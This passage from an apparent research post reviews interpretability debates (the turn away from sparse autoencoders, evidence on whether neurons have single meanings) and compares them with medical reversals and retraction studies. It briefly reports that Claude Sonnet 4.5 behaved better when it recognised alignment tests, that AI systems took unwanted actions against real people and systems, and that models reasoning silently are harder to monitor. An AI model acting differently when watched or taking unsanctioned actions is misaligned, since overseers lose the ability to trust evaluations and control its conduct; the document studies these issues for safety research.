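Smith and colleagues announced in their post that the DeepMind team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploration and said they were not arguing that everyone should stop working on them. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) went further, describing the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now prefers to start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

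According to the post, the team had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs at a given sparsity, without knowing what a lower error would allow anyone to do. Medical researchers would call reconstruction error a surrogate endpoint. The team learned far more from practical tasks. Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of their existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Subtracting a single direction associated with this recognition raised the rate to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

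The choice of practical tasks also drew criticism. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argued that deep discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing the ambitious goal and says it can't rule out success with more time. Barez and colleagues still list ambitious interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, alongside the pragmatic one.

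Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so they are harder to monitor by reading what they write. Another is that Claude and other systems have taken unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to those actions.

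These reasons are about urgency, and they would apply even if a complete decomposition were possible, because it might arrive too late to help with current models. DeepMind's decision, by contrast, rested partly on evidence that SAEs had performed badly. But neither decision is further evidence against SAEs, and counting the announcements alongside the experiments would count some of the same results twice.

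Anthropic also kept working on SAEs and on unsupervised methods generally. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* presented a new variant of SAEs and called them "a valuable tool". A month earlier, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. AI agents equipped with this method outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, whereas SAEs had often done worse than baselines in comparisons of this kind. Other researchers have gone back to neurons, the units that SAEs were meant to replace. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons steer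 models about as well as trained methods do.

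## One claim followed from 2020 to 2026: whether single neurons have meanings

SAEs became popular because many researchers had concluded that a typical neuron has no single meaning. In 2026 several groups argued that this was wrong, or at least no longer true of current models. One of the critics, Nick Cammarata, had helped make the original case.

### The cat neuron and the car circuit

The original evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier and the first network that researchers tried to reverse-engineer in detail. Some of its neurons were easy to describe, such as the curve detectors, which each respond to curves in a particular orientation. But one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard reading that nobody can find anything these three have in common.

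*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) suggested where such neurons come from. It showed a car detector feeding into a set of neurons in the next layer that otherwise seemed to detect dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later layers could recover it, and they called this superposition.

A small example shows how such storage could work. Suppose two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, have to hold three features. Give the features these directions:

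$$(1,\ 0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives that feature's reading. If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values. If the second and third features are both present, the activation is (−1, 0) and their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. The first neuron's value depends on all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic.

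*Toy Models of Superposition*, from Anthropic (2022), showed that small networks can learn arrangements like this when each feature is rarely present. It also observed that neurons with a clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. If superposition is the reason, we learn very little from listing what activates a neuron, because the network could have combined the features in many other ways that work about as well. Researchers would have to find the directions before studying anything else, so they turned to SAEs.

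### Low ratings and an awkward counterexample

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) made the case for SAEs using a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The researchers trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on the same activations, and the latents they examined closely were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

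In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. The descriptions explained more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites this result.

These ratings are good evidence that the neurons were hard to describe, but much weaker evidence for superposition. Bricken and colleagues had trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

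They explained why with a network that has a single neuron, either on or off. There are four equally likely inputs, A to D, and a different token follows each. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two. The average losses are

$$\tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69,$$

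so training favours the neuron with two meanings. The loss is the same whether A and B are two breeds of dog or a dog and a car. The example therefore can't tell us whether a network short of neurons will group related things or unrelated ones, and much of the later dispute is about exactly that.

The same forum post lists other ways neurons can become polysemantic. For example, a network may store only as many features as it has neurons, in perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, even though the features' directions don't overlap.

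### Counting the right numbers

Most researchers who traced circuits used either whole attention heads and layers or SAEs, partly because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that two choices of method explained the apparent advantage of SAEs.

One choice was what to count as a neuron. An MLP first computes an activation $h_j$ for each neuron $j$, then combines the activations into its output:

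$$m = \sum_j h_j\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is a fixed vector belonging to neuron $j$. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the individual entries of $m$. But if a single neuron becomes active, it changes almost every entry of $m$, and in a large model there are thousands of them. A circuit that needs one neuron can therefore seem to need thousands of units. Arora and colleagues also point out that the network applies its non-linear function to each $h_j$ separately, which gives features a reason to line up with neurons. Nothing similar happens to the entries of $m$.

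They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units by importance on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top ones as the circuit. Then they set all the others to their average values and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller.

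The rest of the gap came from the ranking. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two prompts, which is slow and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one gradient because it treats parts of the non-linear functions as constants. For example, the function in Llama's MLPs, SiLU, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the result is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient would give it a credit of 2.18, but RelP holds the factor at 0.88, so the credit equals the result, 1.76.

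With this ranking, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. The SAE circuits needed about as many units. The researchers ran the final test on the unmodified model, so the simplification affected only which neurons they picked. Results on two Gemma models supported the finding. For the models and sentences tested, this overturns the belief that neuron circuits have to be much larger than SAE circuits.

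Even a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. Each of the 200 neurons could do several unrelated things on other text. There are also far more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep over 80% of the preference.

Their second experiment tested meaning more directly. Anthropic researchers had earlier used learned features to trace how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues asked Llama the same question and found 257 important neurons. They chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. Intervening on a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. These interventions are good evidence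 about the chosen neurons, but they reveal little about the other 234.

### The original evidence reinterpreted

In October 2026 Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence. No later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car, and storage is useless without retrieval, so Cammarata now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation. It was the only circuit of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

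Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and all were broadly readable. In small versions one neuron covered many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. A shortage of neurons led to broader categories rather than arbitrary mixtures, which is the opposite of what superposition would suggest.

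When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, many neurons in its late layers were still hard to interpret. The researchers of 2020 were right about that, and the dispute is about why. There is also some evidence for hidden features in the early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and to split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. But a curve at an in-between orientation might activate two neighbouring detectors, and an SAE could assign that combination its own latent even if the network has no separate feature for it.

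For the polysemantic neurons that remain, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron gains new triggers that are each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think its triggers were unrelated.

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B and concerns the *poles* of neurons, meaning the positive and negative sides of their activations. Neurons in many current models multiply two values computed from the input $x$:

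$$h = \operatorname{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x).$$

The second value can have either sign, so the same neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these positive and negative poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

### Roles and outputs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire paper from November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its MLP layers divide their neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%. Neurons therefore seem to have most of their effect when strongly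 active.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because very few random passages mention Colorado, so even a vague description would rule most of them out. A harder test used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the predicted values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

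Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons mainly by what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

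Neurons also have some practical use. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

### What counts as one meaning

The "John" neuron is polysemantic by the standard of 2020, because it responds to both hacking tools and the Bible, but clean by Shone and Dunlap's standard, because it adds the same name in both cases. Which standard is better depends on the use. Someone studying how the neuron affects an answer needs to know its output, but someone using it as an alarm for hacking needs to know what activates it, because Bible study would set off false alarms.

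Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% aren't comparable either, since the first is a share of sampled cases and the second is a share of poles. Counting poles separately also makes neurons look more specialized, because a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side counts as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two sides are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and many of those may have two jobs in total.

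Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they hardly affect the output, and the 2.9% result supports this for one model. But the BERT illusion came from reading only the strongest examples in each collection of text, so the choice of text still matters. testingthewaters, who raised this with Goodfire, also suggested checking whether an explanation of a neuron predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

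Deciding whether two jobs are related also requires judgement, and people are good at finding connections. A rater who knows that "iy" and "do it yourself" activate the same neuron will look for a link and may find one. A fair test would mix pairs of triggers from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, and ask raters how related the triggers in each pair are without telling them which pairs share a neuron.

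### The same measurement on 23 models

The 2.9% figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

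In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still grew about twentyfold.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
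|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, but there is more to interpret for each token. Part of this increase may come from the measure itself. A larger model starts with a lower loss, so an allowance of 2.9% of that loss is smaller in absolute terms.

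These numbers are very different from Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, but the two studies used different tasks. A few neurons may be enough to switch the model's prediction from "has" to "have" when everything else stays at its average value. Predicting ordinary text also requires the neurons that help identify the topic, the grammar and much else, and inneratom-ai set the discarded neurons to zero rather than to their averages.

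The study also qualifies the original result. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had not altered the model's *shared expert*, which processes every token. With its neurons counted, their procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%, which is still small.

inneratom-ai also studied neurons in experts, which look unusually selective on the tokens they receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, these neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. Much of their apparent selectivity in those models seems to come from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

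None of this tests whether the neurons have single meanings. Whether a model needs 200 neurons for a token or 286,000, all or none of them could have a clear function.

### Superposition between the layers

A network with clean neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. The reasons it gives for not expecting superposition in the neurons are not direct tests. One is that overlap everywhere would create too much noise, and another is that a method for splitting MLP weights into parts found fewer active parts than there are neurons.

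Other researchers still hold the older view of neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) describes each neuron activation as contributing to multiple features. But the problem it studies could arise even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Components in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep every signal separate. As a result, two components may have a strong connection in the weights but never interact on real text. Even with single-meaning neurons, researchers could not identify the network's circuits from its weights alone.

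### Three causes of the change

Researchers disagree about whether the claim that most neurons lack a single meaning has been reversed. Recent studies show that neurons are far more useful than researchers believed in 2023, but they differ in what they count as a meaning, and Cammarata's estimate still comes from preliminary audits.

Part of the change comes from the networks. The best evidence is the retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer became readable although its size and data stayed the same. Language models may have changed in a similar way. Arora and colleagues suggest that multiplying two values in each neuron and dividing neurons into experts both favour sparse activations, but they didn't test this by training models with and without these changes.

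Better tools account for another part. In the clearest case, Arora and colleagues got much smaller circuits from the same network by measuring and ranking its units differently. Cammarata gives a simpler example, in which one tool reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

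The rest comes from changing the claim. In 2020, researchers asked whether everything that activates a neuron has something in common. By 2026, they were asking about one pole at a time, about strong activations, or about what the neuron adds to the output. These may well be better questions, but encouraging answers to them don't contradict a discouraging answer to the original.

Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributed, because the median score of 0 out of 14 and the estimate of 90% come from different networks, tools and definitions. Scoring Qwen's neurons with the 2023 rubric and applying the 2026 tools to the one-layer model would help to separate the causes. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

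## What medicine learned from reversed practices and retracted papers

Medicine has a standard test that can settle such disputes, which interpretability lacks, and a longer record of contradicted claims. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so apart from luck, the groups should differ only in their treatment. A *medical reversal* occurs when such a trial finds that a practice doctors already use is no better than an older or lesser one. Several teams have counted these reversals, and others have studied the rather different question of why journals retract papers.

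### Counting reversed practices

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed the original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice. The researchers sorted these by whether the practice was new and whether the results favoured it:

- *Replacement* (756 articles). A new practice beats the current one.
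- *Back to the drawing board* (165). A new practice is no better than the current one.
- *Reaffirmation* (138). An existing practice beats a lesser one.
- *Reversal* (146). An existing practice is no better than a lesser one.

The remaining 139 articles were inconclusive. Only 363 articles tested an existing practice, and 40.2% of those reversed it, slightly more than the 38.0% that reaffirmed it. Under this scheme, most of the comparisons that SAEs lost to simpler methods would be classed as "back to the drawing board", since few engineers were relying on SAEs for those tasks.

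*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the count to 2017, added *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003, and included only randomised trials. A practice was established if its use outside research could be documented, for example in clinical guidelines. A trial counted against a practice if the practice missed the trial's main goal, or failed to beat an older or lesser treatment on an outcome such as survival. When a trial compared two established practices, the more expensive one had to do better. So "reversal" sometimes means that a treatment isn't worth its price, even if it works.

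Of the 396 reversed practices found, about a third were medications and a fifth were procedures. The rest included vitamins, devices, screening tests and wearable fitness trackers. In one trial, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg with a tracker and 5.9 kg without one.

In *The frequency of medical reversals*, Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021) applied similar rules to trials published in three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. They found 64 reversals, or 4% of all trials, and took the low figure as a sign that evidence supports most cancer treatments in use. But about two thirds of the trials tested new practices, and a trial of a new practice can't produce a reversal. The reversal rate is higher if we count only the trials that tested established practices.

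| Count | Studies of any practice | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share of all (%) | Share of established (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 10.9 | 40.2 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13.1 | 24.1 |
| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4.2 | 12.9 |

None of these percentages measures how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to run trials of practices they doubt, and editors choose which trials to publish.

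A single trial can also mislead, so both later counts included a search for systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from all the studies of a question. Herrera-Perez and colleagues started with 415 reversals and dropped 19 that a review had refuted. Reviews confirmed 53% of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive for 28%, while 20% had no review. Reviews that reached a conclusion therefore agreed with the trial in 209 of 228 cases. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because a review counted as confirming a trial only if it included that trial. In oncology, Haslam and colleagues found reviews that confirmed 20 reversals and refuted four, which they removed. They found no review for 41 of the final 64.

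The main weakness of the definition is that a trial can count as a reversal when it missed its goal only because it was too small. One trial on Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list offered women yearly mammograms from about the age of 40. After almost 11 years, the screened group had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. This counted as a reversal because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but the result doesn't show that screening had no effect. The case for reversal is much stronger for another entry, compression stockings used to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Among about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10.0% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and the stockings caused more adverse events (5% against 1%).

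### How highly cited treatments fared

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) started with original claims and checked them against later research. This is a better way to estimate how many claims survive than counting reversals, which starts with the later tests. The sample was 49 treatment studies from 1990 to 2003, each with more than 1,000 citations. Of these, 45 had concluded that the treatment worked.

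Later research contradicted seven of the 45 claims (16%), substantially weakened another seven, and confirmed 20 (44%). Nobody had adequately retested the other 11. Of the 34 retested claims, 14 (41%) failed at least in part. Ioannidis classed a claim as weakened if the later estimate of the benefit was at most half the original, or if the benefit was short-lived or limited to some settings. The contradicted and weakened claims correspond roughly to "overturned" and "narrowed".

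Five of the six original studies without randomisation were contradicted or weakened, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. The trials that were contradicted or weakened were also smaller, with a median of 624 patients compared with 2,165 for the others. One trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody could almost halve deaths from a type of blood poisoning. In a trial more than ten times as large, deaths were 11% higher with the antibody, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

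Citation counts made no clear difference to how often later research contradicted or weakened a reported benefit. Ioannidis also checked 49 less-cited articles from the same journals and years, of which 38 had reported a benefit. Later research contradicted two of these 38 and weakened eight, or 26% in total, compared with 31% for the highly cited articles. Ioannidis did not assume that the later study was always right. Both results can be correct if the patients or accompanying treatments differed.

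### CAST and the trouble with surrogate endpoints

Researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. They can get results from a blood test or a heart trace within days, whereas deaths are rare and slow to accumulate.

The best-known failure involves drugs given to patients after a heart attack. Some of these patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, including encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared such drugs with a placebo and counted deaths. The drugs corrected the heart rhythm but raised mortality. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a review of how doctors abandon treatments, uses this as its standard example of a reversal.

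A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

$$\text{effect on deaths} = a \times b + c.$$

Here $a$ is how much the drug changes the surrogate, $b$ is how much each unit of that change affects deaths, and $c$ is the drug's effect on deaths by every other route. Suppose a drug removes 80% of the extra beats, and each percentage point removed prevents 0.25 deaths per 1,000 patients, for a total of 20 deaths prevented per 1,000. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in 50 of every 1,000 patients, the net result is 30 more deaths per 1,000. A study that measures only heartbeats would report an excellent result, because it measures $a$ but not $b$ or $c$. Even $b$ may be zero if the extra beats are a sign of a damaged heart and not the cause of death.

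Ioannidis's sample contained only two studies that relied on typical surrogates, and later research contradicted the conclusions drawn from both. In one, nine patients with severe lung failure inhaled nitric oxide, and their blood oxygen improved. Five trials with 535 patients then found no clinical benefit. The other study used a set of blood values in women taking hormones as its surrogate.

In a similar case from cancer treatment, some doctors delivered chemotherapy directly into the liver of patients whose bowel cancer had spread there. According to a review cited by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, this shrinks more tumours than ordinary chemotherapy. But in a trial of 290 patients, median survival was 14.7 months with the direct method and 14.8 months without it.

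Surrogates sometimes work. Lowering cholesterol is a surrogate for preventing heart disease, and in Ioannidis's sample the claims for cholesterol-lowering drugs held up well, supported by a combined analysis of about 148,000 people. Hormone therapy also improved women's lipoproteins, the particles that carry cholesterol in the blood, but it did not protect their hearts. Evidence that a surrogate works for one kind of treatment therefore doesn't show that it works for another, because $c$ can differ between treatments.

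### Hormone therapy

By the 1990s, hormones for women after menopause were among the most commonly prescribed drugs in the United States. Much of the evidence that they protect the heart came from the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women. Those who took hormones had 44% fewer coronary events (such as heart attacks) than those who didn't. A randomised trial of 875 women then found that hormones improved their levels of lipoproteins and of fibrinogen, a protein involved in clotting. The researchers argued that these changes should mean less heart disease.

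The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormones prevent heart disease by randomly assigning 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo. Coronary events were 29% more common with hormones. Another large trial, in women who already had heart disease, found no benefit either.

The usual explanation for such a conflict is *confounding*. Women in the Nurses' Health Study decided with their doctors whether to take hormones, and those who did may have been healthier to begin with. Suppose healthy women have a 1% risk of a heart attack, other women have a 3% risk, and hormones do nothing. If 80% of the women who take hormones are healthy but only 40% of the rest are, the risks in the two groups are

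$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 3\% = 1.4\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 3\% = 2.2\%.$$

Hormones would then seem to reduce the risk by 36%. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, while random assignment balances both measured and unmeasured differences on average. Confounding may not be the only explanation, since the women in the studies could also have differed in age or in when they started treatment.

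The two weaker kinds of evidence had supported each other. An observational study showed less heart disease and a small trial showed better blood values, so together they seemed to show a cause and its mechanism. The small trial's measurements were correct, and the only error was inferring from them that heart disease would fall.

The claim that hormones prevent heart disease has been overturned, but the 29% figure alone is a poor summary of their effects. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe the trial's results as a complex pattern of risks and benefits, and they cite a later review which found that hormones don't affect the overall risk of death.

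Claims can also persist after they have been contradicted. Tatsioni (2007) studied how researchers kept defending the supposed benefits of vitamin E for the heart after large trials had found none. Ioannidis likewise found that contradicting a study did not seem to have much effect on how often it was cited.

### Why studies of retractions disagree

Retraction notices usually give a reason, but studies of these notices have reached opposite conclusions about how research goes wrong.

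Nath, Marcus and Druss read the notices for 395 medical and biological papers retracted between 1982 and 2002 (*Retractions in the research literature*, 2006). They attributed 61.8% of the retractions to mistakes and 27.1% to misconduct, and couldn't classify the rest. In one of the mistakes, researchers reported that ecstasy damages the brains of primates, but they had given the animals methamphetamine from a mislabelled bottle.

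Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012) found nearly the reverse in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*. They attributed 67.4% of the 2,047 retracted papers then listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, to misconduct and 21.3% to error. For *Retractions in Rheumatology*, Vettori and Iudici (2026) studied the much larger Retraction Watch database, using other medical papers as a comparison group.

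| Study | Retractions | Period | Misconduct (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | 395 | 1982–2002 | 27.1 | 61.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,047 | Up to May 2012 | 67.4 | 21.3 |
| Vettori and Iudici, comparison group | 15,308 | Up to January 2025 | 77.5 | 13.1 |

The first two studies differ partly because they define misconduct differently. Fang and colleagues included publishing the same work twice, while Nath and colleagues counted only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Removing duplicate publication lowers Fang and colleagues' figure from 67.4% to 53.2%.

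Another part of the difference comes from the sources. Authors often write their own retraction notices and have a reason not to mention fraud. The stated reason for one retraction was flaws in the experiments and data analysis, but Harvard University's investigation found many instances of fabrication. Fang and colleagues therefore also consulted investigators' reports and news coverage, which changed the recorded cause for 158 papers, or about 8% of the total. Even if all 158 were reclassified as misconduct, the misconduct share based on notices alone would still be about 45%, well above Nath and colleagues' 27%.

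Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the periods the studies cover. Retractions for fraud rose steeply in the decade before 2012, and retractions for plagiarism and duplicate publication became common only after 2005. Nath and colleagues' study ends before most of these increases. Repeat offenders also have a large effect on the totals. 38 research groups accounted for 43.9% of the retractions for fraud, and one discovery can lead an investigator to check everything a laboratory has published.

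Small changes in the coding rules can matter just as much. In *Correcting the literature*, fraud accounted for 26% of 123 retractions if manipulated images were included and 9% if they weren't. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* separated research misconduct (20%) from publishing misconduct such as plagiarism (47%), and put questionable data in a third category (42%), whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake. A paper could be in more than one category. Fang objected, in The Scientist's *Do innocent errors cause most retractions*, that the survey had taken the retraction notices at face value.

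Vettori and Iudici's figures depend on a different rule: a retraction notice can list several reasons, and a single instance of misconduct put the paper in the misconduct category. Errors in the manuscript were among the reasons for 8,760 of the 15,308 papers, or 57%, but only 13.1% were classified as errors without misconduct. Their definition of misconduct is also broad and includes authorship disputes and missing patient consent. The most common kind of misconduct was fake or doubtful peer review. The recent totals are partly due to publishers retracting articles from *paper mills*, businesses that sell fabricated papers. These retractions caused a spike in 2023.

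The rising share of retractions attributed to misconduct may mostly reflect what publishers have been looking for, so it doesn't show that honest errors have become rarer. Papers retracted for errors alone are a better guide to honest errors.

### Honest errors

Casadevall, Steen and Fang examined 423 such papers in 2014. Retraction Watch's *Barriers to retraction may impede correction of the literature* (2014) reports that the most common causes were laboratory errors, analysis errors and results that nobody could reproduce. Contamination, for example by the wrong cells, fell from 27% of these retractions before 2000 to 11.5% afterwards, while analysis errors rose from 12.2% to 23.1%. The researchers suggest that purer materials explain the fall and larger datasets explain the rise, but they had no direct evidence for either explanation.

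*The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* found a similar mixture in 884 notices from clinical research. Problems with producing or collecting data appeared in 42% of them, and problems with preparing or analysing data in 28%.

Retraction notices rarely explain how an error happened. For *Opening the black box of article retractions*, Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024) emailed the researchers behind about 5,000 papers that the Retraction Watch database linked to data-handling errors. The 97 usable answers covered 18 kinds of error. The most common was incorrect processing or analysis, followed by mistakes in coding the data. Inattention was the most frequent cause, just ahead of technical problems and miscommunication. About three quarters of the respondents had since changed how they worked.

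Fewer than 5% of those contacted began the survey, so these figures may not be typical. More surprisingly, 120 of the 217 authors who answered the question rejected the premise and said that data errors had not caused their retraction. Some may have been protecting their reputations, but their answers are a reason to be careful with any count that relies on a database's labels.

Many errors also never lead to a retraction. During Nath and colleagues' study period, journals published seven times as many corrections as retractions. Casadevall and colleagues pointed to a paper that claimed a bacterium could build arsenic into its DNA. Other researchers had shown that this was wrong, but the paper had still not been retracted in 2014. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, told Retraction Watch that retraction statistics probably reflect which fields and countries have started to retract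 flawed papers more than they reflect errors in general.

### What carries over to interpretability

The studies of reversals are more useful for interpretability than the studies of retractions, because they cover claims that failed even though nobody had to withdraw a paper. Several of the weaknesses they describe have close counterparts in interpretability.

A probe's accuracy is an observational result, like the finding from the Nurses' Health Study, and a hidden difference between two groups of texts can make it misleading in the same way. The question marks that appeared only in DeepMind's harmless prompts were a confounder. Researchers can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change to its activations, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug. Patching therefore shows what the change caused on that prompt, without random assignment.

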